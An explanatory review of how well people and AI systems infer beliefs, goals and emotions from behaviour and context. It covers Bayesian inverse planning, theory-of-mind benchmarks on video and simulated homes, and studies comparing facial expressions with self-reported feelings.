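# Inferring Mental States from Behaviour and Context: How Far It Can Go, and What It Means for Privacy and AI Oversight

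## What it means to infer a mental state from the outside

Inferring a mental state means working out what a person believes, wants, intends, feels or thinks at a given time from what they do and the situation they are in. Psychologists call the underlying ability theory of mind, or mindreading, and have studied it for decades in children, adults and other primates. In recent years, researchers have given many of the same tests to large language models (AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text). An observer can begin with a camera, a record of someone's actions and some knowledge of their circumstances, without measuring the brain. How much an observer can infer this way matters for privacy and for how people supervise AI systems.

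Suppose a woman steps out of her front door, stops, pats both coat pockets and goes back inside. A neighbour across the street could infer a goal (she wants something she isn't carrying), a belief (she thinks it is in the house), a feeling (mild irritation) and perhaps a passing thought, such as a mental picture of the kitchen counter. The goal is a fairly safe guess, because hardly anyone pats their pockets and turns round without wanting something. The mental picture is close to pure invention, because almost nothing she did points to that thought over any other.

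### Beliefs, desires, feelings and thoughts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers characterise belief as a "propositional attitude", meaning a stance towards a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. A woman who believes the keys are in the house takes that proposition to be true. A desire is also an attitude towards a proposition, but while her belief is true if the keys are in the house, her desire to have them is satisfied only once she has them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands. An intention adds a commitment to act. Someone can want for years to be fit, for example, without intending to go running today. A goal is the outcome that a desire or intention aims at.

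To attribute such a state, an observer has to get both the attitude and its content right, and understand how attitudes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* gives roughly this as the minimum for mindreading. The neighbour needs to understand how attitudes fit together to infer from "she wants her keys" and "she thinks they're inside" that "she's going back in".

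Feelings fit this scheme badly, and researchers often describe them with two scales instead: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and activation (or arousal), which runs from calm to excited. Two numbers are easy to compare across people, but they lose information. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that anger and fear sit close together on these scales although they are very different emotions. The emotion a person feels can also differ from the one their face, voice and body display.

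All of these are states, which come and go, whereas a trait, such as forgetfulness or extraversion, lasts. The difference matters because even things that sound settled can vary a good deal within one person. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which about half the variation in people's intentions to exercise was within the same person over time, and another in which the figure for daily intentions was 71%. Knowing that someone is the type to exercise therefore leaves much uncertainty about what they intend to do today.

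Knowing a person's traits still helps an observer infer their mental state. If a dark bedroom suddenly turns cold, a superstitious person lying in bed may believe that a ghost has come in, while a sceptic may believe that a window has blown open. *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds* (Long, Cuve and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and tested the idea on 55 adults. They watched recordings of mock job interviews, estimated the personality and IQ of each interviewer and candidate, and then guessed their mental states, such as how well the candidate thought the interview had gone. The accuracy of the trait estimates predicted the accuracy of the guesses about mental states, although the size and even the direction of the link varied with the trait and the question.

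Inferring a trait from a short stretch of behaviour is riskier than the reverse. *Affective and interpersonal expression in young adults during simulated interviews* compared observers' ratings of interviewees with the interviewees' own personality reports. In a simulated job interview, the two clearly corresponded for only two of six traits, extraversion and agreeableness. The self-reports describe what a person is like in general, whereas the observers had watched each person do one thing for a few minutes.

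### What the observer has to go on

A single camera frame shows a face, a posture, a direction of gaze and the position of the hands. For the woman at the door, it shows little more than a hand in a pocket. Most of the evidence comes from the sequence of her actions, because stopping, patting her pocket and turning back in that order rules out explanations that each movement alone would allow.

Context is everything else the observer knows about the situation: the setting, what happened earlier, what the person can see, their history. If the neighbour watched the woman's husband drive off with her keys ten minutes ago, the same movements now reveal a false belief. An observer can even infer a mental state almost entirely from context. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on 1,147 two-sentence stories that call for this kind of inference. In one, a can of Pringles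 has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Neither sentence mentions what Mary sees or thinks, but a reader knows that she is unaware of the mould because the can is opaque.

Spoken and written words are also evidence. In speech, activation comes mainly through the voice and valence mainly through the words. But people choose what to say, and may say something false.

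Liu and colleagues distinguish external observations from introspective ones, and an outside observer has only the external kind. Brain scans and implants also provide only external observations. They produce neural data, or measurements of the nervous system, from which someone still has to infer a mental state. A 2024 article in The Conversation gives the example of Noland Arbaugh, a paralysed man who moves a mouse pointer by imagining the movement. His Neuralink implant only needs to roughly identify the neural activity that tends to accompany the intention, and some of that activity may belong to planning or memory. The article also discusses a 2023 system that reconstructed stories from brain scans. It did better than chance but wasn't very accurate, and it worked only on continuous narratives, which make up a small part of mental life. Neural data and behaviour are therefore different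 kinds of evidence for a mental state, and some privacy laws now distinguish between them.

### What counts as a correct answer

Suppose the neighbour says, "She's annoyed, and she's forgotten her keys." There are at least four ways to check. We could ask the woman (a self-report), ask other people who were watching (observer labels), reason from the situation (the door locks itself and her keys are hanging in the hall), or wait to see what she is carrying when she comes out. These checks can disagree. She might say she felt calm while every onlooker says she looked annoyed, and she might come out holding an umbrella even though her keys are in the hall.

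To decide whether someone has inferred a mental state correctly, psychologists have often relied on the situation or on a consensus of observers, and Long and colleagues object to both. In one version of the classic Sally-Anne task, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, Anne moves it under the couch, and the participant has to predict where Sally will look when she returns. The "right" answer (the table) comes from logic. In other tests it comes from a film script, or from whatever most typical adults answer. But Sally is fictional and has no mental states, so an "accurate" answer in such tests is only a logical or typical one. Tests of what a character can see from where they stand do have objective answers, though critics doubt that a line of sight counts as a mental state.

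Long and colleagues addressed this by using real people. Halfway through each mock interview and again at the end, the interviewer and candidate privately rated their own and each other's performance, among other things, knowing that only the researchers would see the ratings. The researchers call these reports ground truth, which is generous, since people can be less than candid even in private and sometimes misjudge their own minds. Still, it is hard to name a better standard for a feeling or a passing thought, though what a person does next may well be a better guide to their goal than what they say.

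Researchers who study judgements of personality have faced the same difficulty. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* follows the psychologist David Funder, who advised using as many criteria as possible: agreement with the person's own account, consensus among observers, and success in predicting behaviour. This advice is harder to follow for states, because a researcher can check for a trait on many occasions but for a moment of irritation only once.

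### Scoring a guess

The simplest measure is the percentage of correct answers, which has to be compared with chance, the score expected from blind guessing. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) ran three language models on several tests with different chance levels. SimpleToM offers two answers, so chance is 50%. DynToM offers seven or eight, so chance is about 13%, and Hi-ToM offers fifteen, so chance is about 7%. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 40.7% on Hi-ToM, roughly six times chance, while GPT-oss-20B scored 13.0% on DynToM, no better than guessing. Scores far below chance suggest a systematic mistake.

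For ratings on a scale, researchers use scores of agreement or association, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship (or no agreement beyond chance). Most of these can also go negative. An ordinary correlation, *r*, asks only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so an observer who rates everyone as much happier than they are can still score 1. The concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, penalises that error:

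CCC = 2 × covariance(x, y) / [variance(x) + variance(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²]

Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures how well raters agree on categories such as "annoyed" or "neutral". It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

The emotions people report can differ widely from those that observers attribute to them. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared the emotions that participants reported during staged customer service conversations with the labels that three outside annotators gave their messages. Alpha, a measure of agreement, averaged about 0.21, so disagreement was nearly four-fifths of what chance would produce. Annotators saw desire when the writer reported feeling neutral, and no emotion when the writer reported annoyance.

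The timing of self-ratings seems to matter as well. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) examined two collections of recorded speech. In MuSE, people delivered unscripted monologues and rated their feelings straight afterwards. The CCC between their ratings and observers' labels was about 0.30 for valence and −0.04 for activation. In IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations, speakers rated themselves after re-watching their own recordings, and the figures were 0.78 and 0.56. The researchers think the re-watching is the likely reason for the higher agreement, which makes sense because speakers who watch themselves are partly judging from the outside, as observers do.

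Whether a system appears to work can depend on the standard it is judged against. El-Tawil and colleagues trained a speech model on observers' labels from podcasts and then tested it on MuSE. Its estimates of activation scored 0.48 against what observers perceived but 0.03 against what the speakers said they felt, so the model had learned to reproduce observers' judgements. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked language models and people to label the emotions in written texts. The models did better than the human annotators in almost every comparison, but both fell well short of matching the writers' own labels.

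Accuracy about passing thoughts has to be scored differently, because there is no list of options or scale. The observer writes down a guess, the person writes down what they were thinking, and coders rate how similar the two are. *Gender and Accuracy in Decoding Affect Cues* lists this among the usual ways of scoring accuracy, and psychologists call the result empathic accuracy. If the woman reports "I left my keys by the kettle", then "I've forgotten something" presumably deserves some credit, with the coders deciding how much, and "I'm going to be late" deserves none.

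### Predicting an action and knowing a state

Predicting what a person will do is different from attributing a mental state to them. Someone can know that the man next door leaves at 7:40 every weekday without knowing what he thinks about his job. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) treats prediction and attribution as separate layers in the design of humanoid robots.

Centaur is an example of prediction without attribution on a very large scale. Its makers further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted people's choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, nevertheless call it a model of "behavior sans cognition". They argue that Centaur proposes no mental mechanism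 and would just as readily fit impossible data, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. A real theory of the mind would rule such data out. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) confirms that Centaur predicts very well, but finds that another language model, Llama Maverick, predicts almost as well, and concludes that predictive success is not evidence of a human-like process.

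Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe attribution as a mapping from observed actions to mental states. A machine that gives the same answers as people may not reach them by the same computation. Someone worried about having their mental states inferred will care mainly about the answers, but the computation matters in unfamiliar situations, because a shortcut that works on standard stories can fail on a slightly altered one.

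SimpleToM shows the reverse case, attribution without prediction. After asking whether Mary knows about the mould, Gu and colleagues asked whether she would pay for the chips or report them. GPT-5, a model from 2025, answered the question about awareness correctly 98.5% of the time but the question about behaviour only 64.4% of the time. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B identified the mental state correctly in 99.4% of cases but the action in only 28.9%. The second figure is well below chance, which suggests that the model kept choosing what Mary would do if she knew what the reader knows. Its answers were therefore not random, even though its average over all the questions was 51.5%. Reminding the model of the mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%, so much of its failure came from not using an inference it could already make.

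With people, the gap also arises because they don't always do what they intend. Jekauc and colleagues report an analysis in which 46% of those who intended to exercise did not. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 109 samples and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising. An observer who knew everyone's intentions would therefore still mispredict what many people do, and inferring intentions from later behaviour would also produce many errors.

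*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested both abilities by having language models play repeated hide-and-seek against computer programs. Each program keeps an explicit running estimate of what the other player will do next, so its belief is on record and a model's report of it can be checked. Training Qwen2.5-7B on good moves improved its play against one such program, but its reports of the program's belief were less accurate than a constant guess. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, also did worse than a constant guess when it had to infer the belief from the history of play without knowing the program's rules. Giving it the correct belief raised the share of its choices that matched the best available move from 66.7% to 96.3%.

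## Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

The neighbour who watched the woman pat her pockets worked backwards from what she did to what she probably wanted. Psychologists and computer scientists have turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation called inverse planning. The observer starts from what someone did and asks which goals and beliefs would have made it sensible. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and some beliefs and works out what to do.

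### How inverse planning works

The observer first lists the goals the person might have and gives each a probability from context alone, before seeing any action. For each goal, the observer then works out how likely someone pursuing it would be to act as this person did. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write it as:

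P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers on the right for each goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

To get the first of those numbers, the observer has to assume something about how people choose. If people always took the best available action, a single detour would rule out a goal for good, and if they acted at random, their actions would reveal nothing. Baker and colleagues assume something in between, that people choose better actions more often but not always:

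P(action | goal, situation) = exp(β × value of this action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The value of an action is how well it serves the goal. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues studied, each move carries a penalty proportional to its length, so the best move is the one that starts the shortest route. β sets how consistently people pick the best option. If there are only two possible steps and one is better by 1 unit, people take the better one half the time when β is 0, 80% of the time when β is about 1.4, and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. An observer who assumes a β of 5 will treat one step in the wrong direction as very strong evidence against a goal, and will be badly wrong if the person was merely distracted.

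For example, a woman is in her kitchen, with coffee in the left cupboard and tea in the right. She knows which is where, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to want either. At each step, someone who wants coffee moves left with probability 0.8, and someone who wants tea does so with probability 0.2. She steps left. The observer multiplies 0.5 by 0.8 to get 0.4 for coffee and 0.5 by 0.2 to get 0.1 for tea, so the probability that she wants coffee is now 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Each step left multiplies the odds of coffee by four, so after a second one they are 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

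All of this assumes that she knows where things are. Without that assumption, the observer has to list goals and beliefs in pairs, and "wants coffee and thinks it is in the left cupboard" predicts the same step as "wants tea and thinks it is in the left cupboard."

| What she wants and believes | At the start | After one step left | After two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants coffee, thinks it is on the left | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
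| Wants coffee, thinks it is on the right | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Wants tea, thinks it is on the left | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Wants tea, thinks it is on the right | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

After two steps the observer can be 94% sure that she thinks the drink she wants is on the left, but the probability that she wants coffee is still 50%, and it would stay there however many steps she took. Only context can separate the two explanations. Suppose the observer saw her put the coffee on the left and the tea on the right that morning, and therefore gives a 95% chance that she remembers where her drink is. The probability that she wants coffee then rises to 77% after one step and 90% after two. Knowing her habits would also help. If she has coffee nine mornings in ten, the observer should start at 90%. More generally, behaviour alone cannot determine what a person prefers.

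### How closely the calculation matches human judgement

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people's guesses about goals follow this calculation. In the first, they told 16 participants that a moving dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked points in a simple maze. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each destination was. The 99 scenes differed in the alien's path, the position of one destination and the shape of a wall in the middle.

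The most telling results came from varying the wall. When it was solid, an alien walking round it could have been heading for either of the two destinations on the far side, and participants rated them about equally likely. When the wall had a gap and the alien walked round anyway, participants thought the lower destination much less likely, because an alien going there would have gone through the gap. They were comparing the alien's path with the others it could have taken, as the formula requires.

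The second experiment showed another 16 participants a longer path and asked what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants watched an alien take between one and four routes to the same place, then predicted which way it would go from somewhere new. The researchers compared the average human ratings with three versions of inverse planning and with the rule of thumb that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlations.

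| Assumption about the alien | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier moment | Route from a new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants what it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best version in the first two experiments because, in most of the scenes, the alien was plainly walking towards one thing. The two differed when the latest step fitted two destinations equally well but the earlier path favoured one of them, because participants used the earlier path, which the rule of thumb can't take into account.

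No version of inverse planning performed best in all three experiments, so the list of candidate goals matters as much as the calculation. If the list is long enough, an observer can explain any path perfectly by treating every wobble in someone's walk home as another errand. To prevent this, the calculation gives complicated goals a lower starting probability, so an extra stop becomes likely only with enough evidence. Large detours through the same spot from several starting points provide that evidence, while one small detour does not. Participants in the third experiment judged in the same way.

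These correlations are very high, but they measure agreement with human guesses, since the aliens, like Sally, had no real goals to check against. The researchers also simplified the inference in advance. In the first two experiments, they gave participants and models the same three destinations to choose from. In all three experiments, they assumed that the alien could see the whole maze and so had accurate beliefs about it.

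Later work by the same group dropped the last assumption. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, modelled how people attribute beliefs and desires together, and Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added what the person can perceive. The kitchen example shows why it helps to infer all of these at once. Suppose the woman opens the left cupboard, sees tea, crosses the room to look in the right cupboard, then comes back and takes the tea. The trip would be pointless if tea had been her first choice. She presumably wanted something else, thought it might be on the right, and saw that it wasn't. To infer this, an observer has to keep track of what she could see from where she stood. The 2017 model predicted people's inferences with high accuracy, though here too accuracy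 meant matching what other people would infer.

### What the start of a movement gives away

The actions discussed so far were choices between a few options, such as left or right, but the way a person moves may also reveal their intention. Someone who reaches for a bottle to pour from it may open their hand or speed up a little differently from someone who is about to drink. Psychologists have tested whether viewers can tell the difference by filming such reaches, stopping the film when the fingers touch the object, and asking viewers to guess what comes next. In some experiments viewers guessed better than chance, but in others they failed to notice differences that sensors detected.

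Sceptics also object that very different intentions can produce the same movement. A man picking up a wallet from a café floor reaches for it in much the same way whether he means to hand it in or keep it. Both intentions make the reach about equally likely, so under the formula, observing it barely changes the probability of either.

A weak cue can become informative when it is seen repeatedly. If a certain grip turns up in 55% of reaches made with one intention and 45% of reaches made with another, seeing it once raises the probability of the first intention from 0.50 to 0.55. Seeing it in ten separate reaches, all made with the same intention, would raise that probability to 0.88. Daily camera recordings of someone would therefore reveal more than a stranger could learn from seeing them once, provided that the cue is real and the intention stays the same.

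The start of a movement is much more useful for predicting the movement itself than for inferring its purpose. In *EgoToM*, Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) cut videos just before someone began a new action and asked viewers what the person would do next. The cuts weren't perfectly timed, so the last few frames sometimes showed the action starting, and the researchers suspect that human viewers made use of this. In one video, the person's hand is already moving towards a pair of scissors. Language models that had only a written description of the scene struggled with the question because the description left out the hand. Such frames help predict the next few seconds of behaviour, but the purpose behind it may remain unclear, as it did with the man and the wallet.

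### AI systems and everyday video

EgoToM is one of several recent tests of whether AI systems can infer goals and beliefs from video. It uses recordings from cameras that people wore during household, outdoor and work tasks, so the viewer sees roughly what the wearer saw and hardly ever the wearer's face. When the recording stops, the viewer picks the wearer's goal from three options, or their belief or next actions from four. The test has just over 1,000 questions on 785 clips. Four people answered 225 of the questions for comparison.

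In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the same test and tried to improve two of them with a method called VisionToM. The method finds the components in each model whose activity differs most between right and wrong answers, then shifts their activity towards the pattern for right answers while the model is answering. They used 30% of the questions to set the size and direction of the shifts and tested the method on the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

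| | Goal | Belief | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 33 | 25 | 25 |
| People | 88 | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 83 | 45 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 46.7 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 35.6 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with VisionToM | 88.9 | 42.0 | 37.6 |

The models match people on goals but fall far behind on beliefs and next actions, largely because of how the researchers wrote the wrong answers. A goal such as gathering wheat into bundles covers several minutes of activity, and most of the video is evidence of it. The wrong answers about beliefs and actions are ones that might well be true of someone with the same goal, so knowing the goal barely helps, much as knowing that the woman was walking left didn't reveal which drink she wanted. A viewer may need an earlier detail to choose correctly. For example, someone who has already checked the oil in a lawnmower is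 unlikely to think that it is low.

GPT-4-Turbo inferred the "correct" beliefs from written accounts of the whole clip, including what the person wearing the camera did afterwards. Nobody asked the wearers what they believed. In an example the researchers gave the model, a person picks up scissors, trims a thread and passes it through a needle, and the inferred belief is that the thread is too thick for the needle's eye. But the person might equally have thought that the end was frayed. The researchers checked the questions by hand, and they acknowledge that a strict division into true and false beliefs can be too rigid. A score of 72% on beliefs therefore shows how often people agreed with a plausible explanation written in hindsight, rather than how often they knew what the wearer thought.

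Liu and colleagues also removed the options and had the models answer in their own words. Two copies of another language model judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had picked the right goal 86.0% of the time, gave an answer that was both true and informative only 20.2% of the time. Most of its statements about goals were true, but nearly two-thirds were too vague to be informative. Its answers about beliefs were almost always specific, but only 28.1% were true.

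The same thing happened when Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *IntentVLM*, tested their system on IntentQA, a set of questions about why people in short videos do what they do, each with five possible answers. The system scored 85.15%, against 78.49% for people. However, a language model that never saw the videos scored 51.55%, when blind guessing would give 20%, so the wording of the questions and options reveals a lot about the right answers. Rahimi and colleagues had also trained their system on other questions from the same collection, which presumably taught it some of the patterns in the right answers.

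IntentVLM is also meant to work without answer options. One model proposes several possible intentions and a second picks the most likely, which loosely follows the logic of inverse planning. On the test videos without options, its answers scored about 19 out of 100 for words shared with the reference answer, slightly below a smaller model from the same family with no special training. This measure is crude because it gives little credit to a correct answer in different words. Even so, Rahimi and colleagues describe the drop in performance as substantial and suggest that the options let a model take shortcuts.

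They also assume that the people in the videos are not deceiving anyone or attempting the impossible. Inverse planning often needs a similar assumption. Someone who walks towards the tea to mislead an onlooker is deliberately acting like someone who wants tea, so an observer who hasn't considered deception as a possible goal will grow more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Simulated households

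AI systems have scored closest to perfect on computer-generated scenes. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) used two tests set in a simulated home, where characters look for objects and talk to each other. In one scene, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. If Jessica thought the magazine was in the cabinet, she was trying to help but was mistaken. If she thought it was on the table, she was probably misleading him. Her words are the same in both cases, so an observer has to judge her intent from what she had seen.

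Their system, PIP-ToM, therefore keeps a separate record of what each character saw, heard, said and did. It then scores each possible answer much as in the kitchen calculation. It multiplies an answer's score by a number above 1 for evidence that supports it and by a number below 1 for evidence against it, and leaves the score unchanged where evidence is missing. For example, if Kevin has searched a cabinet and found it empty, that counts against the magazine being there, but a cabinet he has never opened doesn't count either way.

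With GPT-5.4 as the underlying language model, PIP-ToM averaged 94.56% on MuMA-ToM, a test with several characters, and 95.50% on MMToM-QA, in which one character searches for things. People score 93.47% and 93.00%, respectively. The separate records make a large difference. On MMToM-QA, GPT-5.4 alone scored 98.00% on questions about beliefs but only 49.67% on those about goals, which is no better than guessing between the two options. PIP-ToM raised the score for goals to 91.33%. It still did worse than people on questions about social intentions, such as whether a character meant to help (89.00% against 94.40%).

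Liao and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment with 50 written scenarios, using the older GPT-4o. As in the Sally-Anne task, someone moves an object that a character has seen, either in front of the character or behind their back. Without the separate records, the system always correctly identified where the object was. But when the character hadn't seen the move, it correctly identified the character's belief only 22% of the time, and all 78 of its mistakes gave the object's true location. With the records, its accuracy rose to 99%. This is a natural error for any observer with a fuller view than the person observed, and a ceiling camera usually provides one.

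A simulation can keep a complete record of who saw what, because the software tracks where everyone is standing. PIP-ToM works from a list of events that other tools have already extracted from the video and text. An observer in a real kitchen has to infer from the turn of someone's head whether they noticed the cupboard door, and may not know what they saw yesterday.

### Real classrooms

*MOTOR-Bench* (Yuan, Järvenoja and colleagues, 2026) is a much less tidy test. It uses 1,440 clips, each about six seconds long, of Finnish secondary school students doing science experiments in groups. The researchers blurred the students' faces to protect them. Education researchers gave each clip three labels. The first records whether the students are checking how the work is going, trying to steer it, or both. The second, which the researchers call cognition, records whether the students judge the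 task to be going well or badly, and the third records emotion.

InternVL-3.5, the best single model, scored 26.84 out of 100 averaged over the three kinds of label, and 19.21 on cognition alone. The measure is macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, so a model can't do well by repeating the most common answer. Judging by the proportions of the most common labels, a program that did so would score about 20 overall and about 16 on cognition. The researchers then built a system in which three copies of the model work in sequence, using the guess about behaviour to help guess cognition, and both guesses to help guess emotion. It scored 42.77 overall and 39.81 on cognition.

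There are reasons not to read too much into these low scores. Yuan and colleagues tested fairly old models, including Gemini 1.5, with no training on the task, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. They also give no score for people. Trained labellers agreed with each other reasonably well (0.73 for behaviour and 0.70 for cognition), but they knew the coding scheme thoroughly, unlike an untrained observer. Removing the video lowered the system's score only from 42.77 to 39.47, so most of its performance came from the students' words.

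### From test scores to real people

High scores on scripted scenes with a few answer choices are only limited evidence that a system can read real people. They show that it can compare explanations someone else has written and choose the one that fits best, which is the part of the task that Bayes' rule describes. But the first step of inverse planning is to list the candidate explanations, and the answer choices already include them. An observer in a real kitchen would have to think of "coffee" and "tea" unaided. Results from tests without answer choices suggest that much of the difficulty lies in this step.

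The format is also very common. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes other video tests built in the same way, including MOMENTS, with more than 2,300 multiple-choice questions, and SoMiToM, with 1,225 three-option questions. In their 2025 review of mental-state modelling for robots, Liu and colleagues criticise such tests for lacking authentic data and never requiring a system to reason while interacting with someone. The second criticism matters because an observer who can interact can break many ties. For example, asking the woman whether she would like milk might quickly settle a question that could not be settled by watching her walk, however long the observer watched.

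The gap between the 95% from simulated homes and the 43 from real classrooms doesn't show how much harder real settings are, because the two tests differ in almost everything else too, including the models, the kind of state, the scoring and the source of the correct answers. EgoToM is a better guide because it shows real people doing real tasks. When choosing a person's broad goal from a set of options, several models do about as well as the human viewers. This plausibly holds in ordinary life too, because most of what people do in a kitchen or a workshop serves the same broad goal for minutes at a time.

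The evidence on beliefs is weaker, and better models alone won't strengthen it, because none of these tests compares the inferred belief with what the person reported believing at that moment, the way Long and colleagues did with their mock interviews. A system could score 100% on EgoToM and still be wrong about what the person believed about the thread.

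## Inferring emotion and alertness from the face, body and situation

Unlike the video tests of beliefs, several recent studies of emotion compare what a person's face or voice showed with what that person reported feeling. The two often differ, and AI systems are much better at identifying the emotion shown than the one reported.

### The dispute over facial expressions

Charles Darwin thought that all humans share facial expressions for some emotions, and the psychologist Paul Ekman popularised the idea in the twentieth century. Ekman proposed a small set of basic emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, each of which tends to produce its own facial expression wherever a person grew up. Ekman and Wallace Friesen showed expressions to Westerners and to people in indigenous communities who had seen little of Western culture. For each expression, both groups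 typically picked the same emotion from a list.

Psychologists on the other side, of whom Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best known, think that facial movements depend heavily on the person and the situation. In 2019, Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and three colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They agreed that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also express anger in many other ways, the same movements accompany different emotions, and people often scowl for reasons unrelated to emotion, which can include concentrating.

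An observer therefore needs to know how often people scowl when they are not angry as well as when they are. Suppose a man is angry 5% of the time, and scowls during 30% of his angry moments and 5% of his other moments. By Bayes' rule, seeing him scowl raises the probability that he is angry from 5% to 24%. The scowl is useful evidence, but an observer who concludes from it that he is angry will be wrong about three times in four.

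Ekman's participants chose from a list of answers, as did those in the video tests of goals and beliefs, and this weakens both sets of evidence. Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Valence and Arousal*, describe later studies in which people in indigenous communities named expressions in their own words. People from different cultures then no longer agreed on the specific emotion, only on how pleasant and how activated the face looked. Those two judgements can be enough to pick the expected word from a short list, for instance when only one option is both unpleasant and calm.

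The best evidence that faces carry more detail than this comes from Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watching 2,185 short videos of subjects such as births, funerals, practical jokes and landscapes. After each video, viewers chose which of 34 emotions they had felt and rated the strength of each. Human raters and a neural network then described the expressions without knowing what the viewer had watched, and the researchers tested how well these descriptions predicted the feelings each video produced. The self-reports contained 21 distinguishable kinds of feeling. At least 12 of them could be distinguished from facial expressions, including awkwardness, boredom, confusion and interest, none of which is on Ekman's list. Some feelings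 were still confused with each other, such as fear with anxiety and, more surprisingly, sadness with anger.

These predictions are good only for averages. With enough viewers' faces combined, predicted and reported feelings correlated at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With one viewer's face per video, the figures were 0.26 and 0.14. Viewers differ so much that a single American recording captured only 14.5% of the relevant variation in expression. Combining N viewers captures more:

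share captured = 0.145 × N / (0.145 × N + 0.855)

That is 63% for ten viewers and 89% for fifty. Averaging works because it cancels out whatever is peculiar to each viewer. This helps a studio find out whether a comedy is funny, but not someone who wants to know what a particular person feels. Even the 0.26 measures only how well one face predicted what the average viewer felt. Cowen and colleagues could not say how accurately a face predicts that person's own feelings, because they didn't know how consistently a person would rate the same feeling twice.

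The researchers had also asked the viewers to react expressively, after some people in earlier trials mentioned holding back. Cowen's employer at the time, Hume AI, sells software that measures expressions, which is another reason to want independent replication.

The same data show that a system fitted to faces from one country can fail badly on faces from another. When a model fitted to American faces was applied to Japanese ones, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.01 with what Japanese viewers felt. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers adjusted for how strongly people in each country move their faces. Expressions of amusement, disgust and joy were more than 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. Most of the difference was therefore in intensity, which supports Ekman's side, although only 61 people took part in the Japanese survey.

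*Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested people under more natural conditions. The 148 Korean participants watched videos alone and were told simply to experience the emotions naturally. Software scored their expressions throughout, and they later rated what they had felt. The table gives medians. The facial scores are approximate and cover positive expressions during joyful videos and negative expressions during the others.

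| Type of video | Intended emotion, as reported (0 to 9) | Facial expression (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Joyful | 6.9 | 22 |
| Anxious | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Sad | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | none intended | 0.5 |

People reported slightly more sadness at the sad videos than joy at the joyful ones, yet they showed hardly more negative expression at the sad videos than at the neutral ones. This may be partly because the software averaged its scores over each whole video, so a brief grimace would barely change the score. Even so, people who smiled more reported more joy, while negative expression was linked to reported sadness only weakly or not at all. Women reported more sadness than men at the sad videos but didn't show more, and they showed more joy than men at the joyful videos but didn't report more.

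The software also made some basic mistakes. Choi and colleagues removed seven people with implausibly high scores, and when they checked, they found that the software had misclassified some people's eyebrow shape or make-up as sadness and naturally large eyes as fear.

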